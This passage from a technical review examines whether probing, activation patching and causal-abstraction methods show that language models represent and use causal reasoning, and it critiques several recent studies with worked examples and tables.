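A linear probe can do much less on its own, so its success suggests that the information is easy to read. Suppose one coordinate of the internal state records whether a patient's illness is severe and another records whether she was treated. A linear probe can recover either fact. But if the label is whether exactly one of the two is true, no linear probe gets more than three of the four combinations right, even though the two coordinates fully determine the label.

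Even information that is easy to read from a model's internal states may play no part in its answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes errors in which a model picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer still found the right value 74% of the time.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests more directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds. It splits the direction of a true/false statement probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of outputs. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. *Causality is Key for Interpretability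 Claims to Generalise* (2026) puts probing on the association rung of Pearl's ladder, since a probe shows only that states and labels are correlated.

### Controls for what the probe learns

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the states of ELMo, an older language model. They then gave every distinct word a random part of speech, the same one wherever it appeared, and trained the probes again. Grammar could not help predict these labels, so a probe had to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

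| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

We can infer almost nothing about ELMo from the neural network's score, because the network could learn nearly any labelling of the words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe scored slightly lower on the second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 points).

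A simpler control shuffles the labels among individual examples. A probe should then do no better than chance on new examples. If it does better, information has probably leaked from the training set into the test set. Shuffling cannot show whether a probe has memorised the label for each word, because it breaks the link between word and label.

Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the states genuinely encode the property. This is too strong, since a control task only rules out the shortcut it imitates. The score on random labels doesn't measure the probe alone either, because states that make each word easy to recognise would raise it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the states contribute nothing to this score.

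Other shortcuts need their own checks. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a probe on hidden states at the end of a prompt to predict whether a model will write a correct program. The probe scores 0.881 (0.5 is chance), but prompt length alone scores 0.657. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could rely on a state's position in the written reasoning, so one control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes still outperform this control.

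Another test uses kinds of question that the probe was not trained on. In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct records of controlled interventions in invented systems. Each prompt ended with a yes-or-no question about which variable an action directly affects or how long the effect takes. They trained probes on twelve families of systems and tested them on six others. Each score below is the average of the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and the accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no", so guessing gives 0.5.

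| Source of the answer | New families | Renamed tokens | Changed delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the question, without the record | 0.736 | 0.611 | 0.000 |
| Qwen's own Yes or No | 0.653 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.958 | 0.847 | 0.583 |
| Nonlinear probe, last layer | 0.944 | 0.875 | 0.250 |

The score of 0.958 on unfamiliar systems may not show that Qwen had extracted the causal structure. Predictions from the question's words alone scored 0.736, even though the answer depends on the record. When the delays changed, the word patterns that had predicted "yes" now predicted "no", and predictions from the words alone scored zero. The nonlinear probe scored well below chance, which suggests that it had learned some of the same patterns. The linear probe did better, but its score of 0.583 was close to chance.

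### The Causal Tongue-Tie study

The claim that models encode correct causal answers that they fail to give comes from *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, May 2026). Ding and Zhang used 80 CLadder questions whose stated evidence contradicts common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe on ordinary questions, where the evidence and common sense agree, and applied it unchanged to these 80. On the same run of the model, they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token.

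| Model | Probe | Yes/No answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.969 | 0.350 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.994 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.994 | 0.500 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.994 | 0.525 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.981 | 0.487 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.975 | 0.475 |

The paper's main text mentions eight models, but its full results list nine: seven sizes of Qwen2.5, plus Mistral and DeepSeek. The two Qwen models missing from the table above fit the same pattern. The paper also describes the choice of layer in two different ways, but this matters little because two layers fixed in advance gave at least 0.919 on every model.

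Ding and Zhang use these results to argue for judging a model on both its internal signal and its answer:

| | Right Yes/No answer | Wrong Yes/No answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe recovers the answer | The model holds it and gives it | "Causal Tongue-Tie": the model holds it but doesn't give it |
| Probe does not recover it | "Causal parrot": right without an internal signal | The model neither holds it nor gives it |

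An ordinary test doesn't distinguish between the two rows. They conclude that a right answer need not mean that the model has understood, and a wrong one need not mean that it can't. This follows logically, but whether these models belong in the upper right cell depends on what the two columns of scores measure.

### Whether the answers follow common sense

Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.537 on ordinary questions and 0.500 on the 80 that contradict common sense, which is close to guessing on both. These scores don't fit Ding and Zhang's claim that the models' stated answers revert to common sense. If they did, the models should do well on ordinary questions and badly on the 80.

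They also argue that the low scores do not come from a habit of saying "Yes", because the correct answer is "Yes" to only 47.5% of the questions. However, their breakdown shows that Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek said "Yes" to all 80 questions, so each scored 0.475. Nothing in these two models' answers indicates that they weighed the evidence against common sense.

A differently worded question gives their account more support. When Qwen2.5-7B was asked whether the story's cause produced its effect, the right answer was always "Yes", but the model was correct only 17.5% of the time and often put nearly all its probability on "No". It scored at least 98.8% when it had to choose between an arrow from cause to effect and one from effect to cause. The correct arrow was always option A, so a preference for A would have raised its score. But that preference can't explain everything, because the model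 scored below 40% when options A and B were versions of "Yes" and "No" and A was again correct.

The models seem to represent the direction of causation in the story, but still fail to use it to answer "Yes". Representing that direction is a much smaller achievement than working out the answer to a CLadder question.

### What the probe was trained to recognise

A bigger problem is that the probe can separate its labels without weighing any evidence. For each question about whether A causes B, Ding and Zhang made a partner question about whether B causes A. They trained the probe on 80 questions in the original order and 80 in reverse. The probe can tell these apart if the state records only whether the question names the two variables in the same order as the story does.

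The two columns of scores appear to cover different sets of questions. A score of 0.994 fits 159 right answers out of 160 but no number out of 80, while the Yes/No scores all fit 80 questions. Since "Yes" is correct for fewer than half of those 80, "original order" can't be the same label as "Yes". The gap of about 50 points is therefore between scores on an easy task and a harder one.

This would also explain why the smallest model reaches 0.969. A network with half a billion parameters is unlikely to work out treatment effects almost perfectly before it writes anything, but it can easily match the order of two phrases. The timing also fits this explanation, since in Qwen2.5-7B a probe for the same label on ordinary questions is at chance before the first layer and scores 0.988 by layer 4 of 28.

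Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label is "partly confounded with question format". Their selectivity of 30 to 36 points doesn't remove the problem, because the control task gave each pair of variables a random label that was the same in both orders. A probe that had learned only word order would do well on the real task and badly on the control, and so would also have high selectivity.

Ding and Zhang ran several further tests of wording. In one, on Qwen2.5-14B, they removed causal verbs, and the probe still accepted all 20 true causal links. When they added "a causes b" to stories with evidence against it, the probe rejected all 20, so it was not just detecting the word "causes". But when two variables shared a common cause and neither affected the other, the probe accepted a direct link in all 20 cases. Someone who reads the hospital's raw figures and ignores severity makes the same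 mistake. Ding and Zhang attribute these errors to ambiguous templates.

They then wrote better templates for six kinds of story, including direct causes, common causes and mere correlations. Two kinds had identical observational wording and differed only in the prompt's information about interventions. A probe trained on these stories got every one right, and so did the model in its stated answers, so there was no gap between the two. The paper says that the gap survives this control, but its results show a gap with the confounded label and none with the careful one.

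Rewording the original questions also lowered probe scores. New probes, each trained on one of five templates, scored at least 0.95 on that template but averaged only 0.672 on templates they were not trained on, with some at chance. However, a probe trained on CLadder scored 0.844 and 0.913 on two sets of CounterBench questions, which use invented names, suggesting that it had learned something more general than CLadder's vocabulary. But those scores are from layer 24, the best of the layers tried. At layer 16, which the study uses elsewhere, they were 0.506 and 0.606.

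The wording controls show that the models' internal states contain information about the order of cause and effect, in a form that depends heavily on phrasing, but they are not enough to show that the models inferred answers they failed to express. The gap between internal states and stated answers may also be specific to older models and immediate answers. GPT-5.5 scored 95% on such questions when it reasoned first, so a hidden answer could do only slightly better.

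### Removing, moving and copying the state

Ding and Zhang did more than probe. In Qwen2.5-7B, they took the difference between the states for each question and its reversed partner, and found the main direction $V$ along which these pairs differ. They then removed it from every state:

$$h \;\to\; h - VV^\top h$$

Before the removal, the model gave different next-token probabilities for a question and its partner. The removal eliminated 96% of that difference, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). Removing a random direction changed almost nothing, and removing one computed from nonsense questions cut the difference by 32%.

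This is evidence that the direction affects the output, which no probe score could provide. It is weaker evidence about causal judgement. The researchers chose $V$ because the paired states differ along it, and removed it at the last layer, so it would be surprising if the outputs had stayed far apart. The measure also does not depend on which answer is right.

Another comparison used LEACE, a method designed to erase everything a linear probe could use to predict a label. It cut the difference in output by only 22%. If LEACE worked as designed, most of that difference came from something other than the label the probe reads. The direction $V$ could include this other factor, since paired prompts may differ in many ways at once.

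Next, they moved the state along $V$ without removing anything. Setting the state's value along $V$ to the average for ordinary questions changed accuracy on the 80 questions from 0.500 to 0.512. A much larger shift lowered accuracy to 0.487 and raised the share of "Yes" answers only from 67.5% to 71.3%. With 80 questions, the study could miss a change of up to about ten points, but $V$ clearly doesn't control whether the model answers "Yes" or "No".

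The last experiment used the 42 questions that contradict common sense and that the model got wrong. For each, the researchers replaced the whole final-token state with the one from an ordinary question that the model had answered correctly. The two questions nearly always had the same type of causal graph.

| What replaced or changed the state | Now correct, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| The question's own state | 0 |
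| The average difference between donors and recipients, added on | 8 (19%) |
| The state from a random question | 13 (31%) |
| The state from a matched ordinary question | 24 (57%) |

Ding and Zhang interpret the 57% as a sign that the donor's state carries enough information to correct the answer. It does, but probably only because it carries the donor's answer. They copied the state at the end of the last layer, and the model chooses its next token from that state alone, so no later step can combine the donor's information with the recipient's story. If the donor led to "Yes", the recipient must now lead to "Yes" too, whatever the evidence in its own story supports.

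The copied state may carry only the answer to a different yes-or-no question, which would be right whenever the two questions happened to have the same answer. The 95% interval for the 57% runs from 43% to 71%, so it includes the 50% expected by coincidence. A more informative experiment would copy the state at an earlier layer and check whether the answer changes in a way that depends on the evidence in the prompt that receives it.

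### Readable long before it matters

A network's states may contain a direction that predicts the right answer. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, September 2026) examined whether networks start using such a direction as they train. It studied Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout their training, at six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. The four tasks involve contrasts between answer formats, sometimes with distracting cues or a strong prior expectation, and none is a causal question.

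At each point, Xun measured how well a probe could predict the right answer, how well the model's own output could, and whether adding the probe's direction to the state moved the output towards the answer. The third measure compares the effect $e$ with the effects of random directions of the same length:

$$z = \frac{e - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

The probe scored at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. The 12-billion-parameter model's output scored 0.524 at that point (0.5 is chance) and reached 0.909 only at the end of training. So the probe could read the information long before the model's answers reflected it.

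Adding the direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. Four of the other five were early in training and moved the output away from the right answer. The fifth helped, but the effect was gone by the next saved copy. Even if the directions did nothing, about two of the 48 results would be expected to fall outside the usual range by chance, so the five exceptions are weak evidence of an effect.

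These directions never reliably influenced the model's output, although the title suggests that influence arrives late. At the end of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's output scored 0.968, but pushing its state along the probe's direction still had no detectable effect. The model must have been using something else to produce its answers, so a direction can predict the answer very well without helping to produce it.

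A more sensitive test might have found small effects. The measurement was about eight times noisier in the largest model than in the smallest, and Xun tried only one direction at one layer at a time. Repeating the test on two models from another family, OLMo-2, gave similar but weaker results. The probes also succeeded very early in training, which suggests that the label was closely tied to surface features of the text, as it was in the Tongue-Tie study. Probes can succeed even on untrained networks, so a near-perfect score after 1,000 steps does not prove that a model has learned much.

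### What success and failure show

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can predict its label from the model's internal states, on questions like those in the test. Its relevance to causal reasoning depends on the label. In the hospital example, the label should be whether the treatment helps after weighting the results for severe and mild cases. The researcher would have to vary the figures so that neither the raw recovery rates nor the rates among severe cases alone predict the label, and test the probe on types of story not used to train it.

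If the probe passed, the state would very likely contain the result of the weighting, or something that nearly always agrees with it. The researcher still wouldn't know whether the network uses this result or how it arrived at it. Looking for intermediate values might help show how, but even this is easy to get wrong. A model that weights individual patients has to divide 1 by the treatment probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 1.25 and 5. A linear probe could produce both numbers from a state that stores only the probabilities, because 6.25 − 6.25 × 0.8 = 1.25 and 6.25 − 6.25 × 0.2 = 5. The researcher would need to test many different probabilities to tell whether the model had done the division or only copied the probabilities from the prompt.

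A failed probe is harder to interpret. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network showed that a probe can miss information the network uses, and *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) allows for this when interpreting low scores. A probe may also fail because it has learned the wrong rule. When Ding and Zhang excluded both kinds of story with matched wording from the probe's training, it scored 0.083 on the direct causes, far worse than guessing. A researcher who trusted that score would have classed the model as a causal parrot, even though the model answered every one of those questions correctly.

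Failure to find causal information is more informative if several kinds of probes fail at every layer, and if the same method finds something the model must have stored, such as the recovery rates in the prompt.

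## Changing internal states to test a proposed mechanism

To find out whether a network uses the information a probe can read, researchers change an internal state and see what happens to the answer. In activation patching, the new state comes from another run of the same network.

### Activation patching, step by step

The hospital question has an original version, in which the treatment helps, and a swapped version, in which it harms. A patching experiment could use them like this:

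1. Clean run: give the model the original version and save its internal states. Record how much it prefers "Yes" to "No", measured as the difference between the two words' logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities). Suppose the difference is 4.
2. Altered run: give the model the swapped version. Suppose the difference is −2, so the model says "No".
3. Patched run: give it the swapped version again, but at one layer and one token position, replace the state with the one saved from the clean run. Let the later layers run as usual.
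4. Measure the change. If the difference is now 2.5, the effect is

$$E = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{altered}}} = \frac{2.5-(-2)}{4-(-2)} = 0.75$$

An effect of 0 means the copied state made no difference, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. Researchers repeat this measurement for many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

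A high effect shows that the copied state is sufficient to bring back the clean answer in the altered run. To test whether a state is necessary, researchers copy in the other direction, from the altered run into the clean one, and see whether the clean answer disappears. The two tests can disagree when several components share the work:

| How two components contribute | Copy one clean state into the altered run | Copy one altered state into the clean run |
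|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Clean answer returns | Nothing changes |
| Both are needed | Nothing changes | Clean answer disappears |

Patching can only detect information that differs between the two prompts. Both versions of the hospital question ask about treating everyone, so this experiment can't show how the model distinguishes treating everyone from observing who was treated. A better pair of prompts for that would use the same records, with one asking how often treated patients recover (58%) and the other asking how often patients would recover if everyone were treated (70%).

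The value of a patching experiment also depends on where the state is copied. Copying the last token's state after the last layer always transfers the answer, which is why the patching in the Tongue-Tie study showed so little about the mechanism.

Researchers can also ablate a state, which means overwriting it with zeros, an average or random noise. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that ablation can show whether a network uses a concept but not how.

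### Swapping the same step in an algorithm and a network

A stronger test starts from a proposed algorithm that predicts the exact result of each swap. If the predictions hold, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that responds to interventions in the same way. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm adds $a$ and $b$, then adds $c$ to the result.

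If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), the algorithm's intermediate sums are 1 + 2 = 3 and 4 + 5 = 9. If we run the algorithm on the base input but replace its intermediate sum with 9, it returns 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then copies the network state that supposedly holds the intermediate sum from the source run into the base run. If the network outputs 12, the prediction was right.

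The number 12 is a good sign because it is the correct answer to neither input. But this particular swap can't identify which two numbers the network has added, because each source number is exactly 3 more than the base number. A less regular source distinguishes all the possibilities:

| What the copied state holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
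| $a$ alone | 9 | 7 |
| $b$ alone | 9 | 9 |
| $c$ alone | 9 | 12 |
| $a+b$ | 12 | 10 |
| $a+c$ | 12 | 13 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 15 |
| $a+b+c$ | 15 | 16 |

Geiger and Lu's definition therefore requires the outputs to match for every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers test many pairs and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

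A high IIA can be weaker evidence than it seems when the answers are yes or no. If the algorithm predicts that half the swaps will leave the answer unchanged, a state that the network ignores completely will still score 50%. Reporting a separate score for the swaps that should change the answer helps reveal such cases.

The copied state might instead hold $a$ and $b$ separately, before the network adds them. Every output in the table would be the same as if the state held $a+b$. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies this kind of partial progress in GPT-2 small, an early open language model, by comparing the IIA of several candidate algorithms at each layer. The candidates include the three ways to add two of the numbers first and the case in which the network has already added all three.

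Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on a language task, in which a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combine words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. A network based on BERT, an older language model, got 88% right, and swaps showed that it partly followed the steps of a logical algorithm. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no sign of following them.

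The same approach could show which method a model uses on the hospital's records. Suppose it weights individual patients, so that each treated severe patient counts as 1.25 people. In another hospital, where doctors treat half the severe patients, that weight would be 2. Copying only the weight of 2 into the original run should then produce 200 × 2 + 90 × 5 = 850 recoveries in 1,000, or 85%, which is wrong for both hospitals. A model that instead averages over the two groups doesn't use the treatment probability, so its answer should stay at 70%.

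### Searching for the right direction

This experiment requires copying the weight without copying the rest of the state. A quantity may lie along a direction that spans many coordinates. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for such directions by trial and correction.

Suppose the adding network has a state with two coordinates, and it stores the intermediate sum $s$ and the third number $c$ as

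$$h = (0.6s + 0.8c,\;\; 0.8s - 0.6c)$$

The base input has $s=3$ and $c=3$, so its state is (4.2, 0.6). The source has $s=9$ and $c=6$, so its state is (10.2, 3.6). Copying only the first coordinate makes the network output 14.4, and copying only the second gives 6.6. The predicted 12 appears only if we copy the part of the state that lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). In general, the new state is

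$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + QQ^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

where the columns of $Q$ are the chosen directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Here it comes to (7.8, 5.4), the state that the network would have for $s=9$ and $c=3$.

In a real network nobody knows $Q$ in advance. The search starts with arbitrary directions, makes swaps for many pairs of inputs, and compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions. It then adjusts $Q$, but not the network's own parameters, to reduce the mismatch, and repeats. Geiger and colleagues report that the search worked on a small network trained to judge, given two pairs of shapes, whether the shapes are equal in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. This algorithm was not apparent from the network's weights, but the search found directions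 that matched it.

The search adjusts the directions to raise the agreement that IIA measures, so a fair test uses input pairs that were left out of the search. Running the same search for rival algorithms also helps, because more than one may pass the test.

### "So" and "yet"

Bhattacharyya and Wein patched models on a task that uses causal language. In *For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026), the model fills a blank with "able" or "unable". If John studied hard, "so" he was able to pass, "yet" he was unable to. They call the first relation causation and the second antithesis. A negative verb reverses the answers, and adding "not" reverses them again:

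| Start of the sentence | Reversals | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| John studied hard, so he was… | 0 | able |
| John studied hard, yet he was… | 1 | unable |
| She breaks rules, yet she was… | 2 | able |
| She did not break rules, yet she was… | 3 | unable |

Without worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral-7B-Instruct had 0.80. Bhattacharyya and Wein then copied internal states between matching sentences. Copying the state at the word "so" or "yet" changed the answer only in early and middle layers. Copying it at the last token flipped the answer at around layer 15 of 32. They conclude that early layers encode the relation that the word signals, middle layers combine it with the rest of the sentence, and later layers mostly pass the decision on.

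This gives a plausible account of where the models handle "so" and "yet". But the answer depends only on whether the number of reversals is odd or even, so a model could do the task by recognising good and bad beginnings and counting the reversals. Writers use "so" when they think one thing led to another, but the model doesn't have to predict what would happen if someone made John study, or say whether he would have passed without studying.

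### Two steps or one

Many causal questions require an intermediate result, and two studies looked for such results in models answering simpler questions. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave models 18 tasks that join two steps, such as finding a book's author and then that author's year of birth. The models often failed even when they could do each step separately. In such cases, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed at least 20% of the time in every task, and every time in some tasks.

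When the model succeeded, it seemed to reach the answer either through an intermediate result or directly. The researchers translated its internal states into words with the logit lens, which treats each layer's state as if it were the final layer's. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite usually appeared along the way, but when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared. Across tasks, 82% of examples had either a strong trace of an intermediate result or almost none. The strength of the trace was only weakly related to accuracy.

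To test whether the intermediate word mattered, Khandelwal and Pavlick copied a state from a German version of the task into a Spanish one. Suppose the Spanish run starts from "bogus", whose opposite is "authentic", and the German run from "philosophical", whose opposite they give as "practical". If the copied state holds "practical", the Spanish run should move towards "práctico", which is not the correct answer to either prompt. On average, such answers did become more likely, but so did the German run's own answer, so the state seems to have contained more than the intermediate word. In an arithmetic task, copying the state mainly transferred the other run's final answer, which is not evidence of an intermediate step.

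Failing to find a trace is weaker evidence than finding one, as with a failed probe. Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge this, though a second decoding method gave similar results.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic examined one such inference in more detail. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers built a replacement for parts of the network from 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable idea such as Texas. They used this replacement to graph which features affected which, then tested the graph on the original model.

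Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When the features for naming a capital were suppressed, the model gave answers that were not capitals. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

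This is strong evidence that "Texas" was a step on the way to "Austin" in this case. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin that worked alongside the two-step route. Recall and inference can therefore both contribute to the same output, so there may be no single answer to which of them the model used.

Most of the steps in these two studies are stored facts, and the rest are simple operations such as adding 100 or reversing a word. With the California swap, the researchers made the model answer as if Dallas were in California. They didn't ask it to suppose this and work out what would follow, which would be closer to a counterfactual question. The tasks also have no confounders, so these experiments can't show whether a model would adjust for one.

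### A graph learned from the prompt

*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to testing how a model learns a causal structure. It links 16 unrelated nouns in either a four-by-four grid or a ring, an arrangement the model could not have recalled. The prompt is a random walk along the links, and Llama-3.1-8B has to predict a word that could come next. The model might work out the overall shape, or it might rely on induction heads, which find earlier uses of the current word and copy what followed them.

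The researchers made 200 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one walk on the grid and one on the ring, both 1,400 tokens long and ending at the same word. They copied the last token's state from the grid run into the ring run and measured how far the predictions moved towards the word's neighbours on the grid. They looked separately at "held-out" neighbours, whose links to the current word had not appeared in the ring prompt.

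| Layer | Effect of the patch | Preference for held-out grid neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

Kowalyshyn and colleagues take the rise in the last column as evidence that the model does more than replay transitions it has seen, but they held those links out of only one of the two prompts. The copied state comes from the other, the grid prompt, where a walk of 1,400 steps crosses each of the grid's 24 links about 58 times on average. The model could have copied its predictions from that walk, and the patch could then have carried them into the run with the held-out links. The effect of nearly 1 at layer 30 is unsurprising, because little of the network remains after that layer.

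Another experiment used steering, which adds the same vector to many different states. The vector was the average difference between states from grid and ring prompts, multiplied by a chosen strength. It was added to the last token's state in new ring prompts. The controls were random vectors of the same length and vectors computed after shuffling the labels.

| Strength | Grid minus ring | Random vector | Shuffled labels |
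|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.192 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| 5 | 0.449 | 0.019 | −0.006 |

This is better evidence than the patch, because one vector can't contain a separate answer for every current word. But the vector might still not represent the grid's shape. Words in the middle have more neighbours than words at the corners, so a vector that just favoured the middle words might help on average. Steering was also much less effective on the held-out links. The researchers conclude that the model combines copying with some representation of the structure.

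A clearer test would leave one link out of both prompts and see whether the model still treats those two words as neighbours. Even if it did, this would not show knowledge of interventions, because the links have no direction and the prompts contain only observed walks. To test for that knowledge, the prompt would have to say that someone had blocked a link or forced the walk to a certain word. To test counterfactual reasoning, it would also have to ask where a particular walk would have gone if the blocked link had been open.

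### States that no prompt would produce

Patching or steering a network may put it in a state unlike any it produces by itself, and its response may then have little to do with how it normally works. Geiger and colleagues warn about this for steering in particular, which might change the state along a direction where its value is normally the same for every possible input. Researchers would then have found a way to control the network that plays no part in its ordinary reasoning.

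Researchers prefer to swap values between real runs because the copied values at least occur for some input. The combination of copied and original values can still be one that no input produces. In the adding network, the patched state (7.8, 5.4) is harmless because the ordinary input (4, 5, 3) also produces it. But no ordinary prompt puts the language model in a state that represents Dallas as being in California.

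Lindsey and colleagues went further from normal conditions by setting features to negative multiples of their usual values. Still, they had labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, and the new outputs made sense, whereas a badly disturbed network would be unlikely to answer "Sacramento". When they replaced Texas with a place that isn't a US state, they sometimes had to change the features more strongly, and they suggest that such features may fit the original circuit less naturally. In the graph study, the random vectors of equal length rule out the possibility that any equally large change would have the same effect.

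### Components that compensate

When researchers remove one component of a model, others may compensate for its loss. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that contributed more to the right answer after they removed the heads that usually supplied it. A researcher who saw only the final answer might have thought the removed heads did nothing.

The shortcut from Dallas to Austin could similarly hide an effect. If the model had kept answering "Austin" with the Texas features suppressed, the two-step route could still have been real, because the shortcut could have produced the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that mechanisms missing from their graphs can overwhelm an effect the graphs predict.

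One remedy is to change several components at once. Another is path patching, which Geiger and colleagues describe as a swap that affects only chosen connections. The researcher freezes other components at the values they had in the original run, so they can't respond to the change. This isolates one route, but it puts the network in a state it would never reach on its own.

### Results from one template

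Clean and altered prompts usually have to line up word for word, so researchers tend to use short sentences made from a template. Bhattacharyya and Wein required the two sentences in each pair to have the same number of words, and patched only examples the model got right. The model may not use the mechanism they found for ordinary writing.

Bhattacharyya and Wein's own results show how much the prompt can matter. They estimated which 1,000 connections in the network had the most influence, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The two lists shared 51% of their connections, and only 33.9% for sentences with negative verbs. They interpret the 51% overlap as a stable core, which is reasonable because two random lists from a network of this size would share almost nothing. But adding a few examples still replaced about half of the most influential connections, although the task was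 the same.

When the prompt format was fixed, sentences with positive and negative verbs had more in common (60.8% without examples and 79.4% with them). For these sentences, the format apparently mattered more than the verb. A researcher who finds a step that adjusts for severity in the hospital question should therefore look for the same step in stories about farms and schools, with the figures in a different order, before calling it the model's method.

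Lindsey and colleagues claim only that their cases prove certain mechanisms exist in particular contexts. They say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The models that outsiders cannot open

Patching requires access to a model's internal states, which the companies behind many of the best models don't give outsiders. The other three studies patched open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra, which made the best decisions on the CausalDS data-analysis exams, is closed. OpenAI's o4-mini failed on 18% of the two-step questions for which it knew both steps, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, but Khandelwal and Pavlick could only speculate about why o4-mini did better because it is proprietary.

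Results from small models are a poor substitute for results from large ones if the small models can't do the task. The small models in Caliper did only slightly better than chance on CLadder, so patching them would mostly show how they guess.

A company can study its own model, as Anthropic did. Outsiders can look through the graphs that Lindsey and colleagues published, but they can't repeat the swaps or try prompts the researchers didn't choose. The study also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model released in 2024, on questions much easier than those in CausalDS.

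Patching is difficult even when researchers have access to a model's internals. Some strong models are open, including GLM 5.3, which had the lowest overall error on the hard CausalDS exam. But models that do well on such tests usually write out long reasoning before answering, while these patching studies mostly examine the computation behind a single token. A model with 32 layers that writes 1,000 tokens has 32,000 places to patch, even if researchers treat each state as a whole. The model will also soon write different words in the clean and altered runs, so a step in one run may have no matching position in the other.

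## Why one network can fit several explanations

In the CausalDS exams, the most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect was identifiable when it was not. Researchers who study a network's internals can make the same mistake about their own explanations. An explanation of a network is identifiable if the evidence and assumptions rule out all others. In very small networks, researchers can check this by listing the alternatives, and they have usually found many.

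### Two circuits in one network

Suppose a network receives two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and says yes if exactly one of them is 1. This is the xor function from the example with two coins. Between the inputs and the answer it has four neurons:

- $h_1$ is $a + b$.
- $h_2$ is 1 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise 0.
- $h_3$ is 1 if only $a$ is 1, and otherwise 0.
- $h_4$ is 1 if only $b$ is 1, and otherwise 0.

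The network says yes if $h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4$ is more than 0.5.

| $a$, $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

If we switch off $h_3$ and $h_4$, the network still gets every answer right, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ compute "at least one, but not both". If we switch off $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead, it also gets every answer right, because $h_3$ and $h_4$ compute "only $a$, or only $b$". A circuit is a part of a network that produces some behaviour. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by running it without the rest of the network, and both pairs pass that test.

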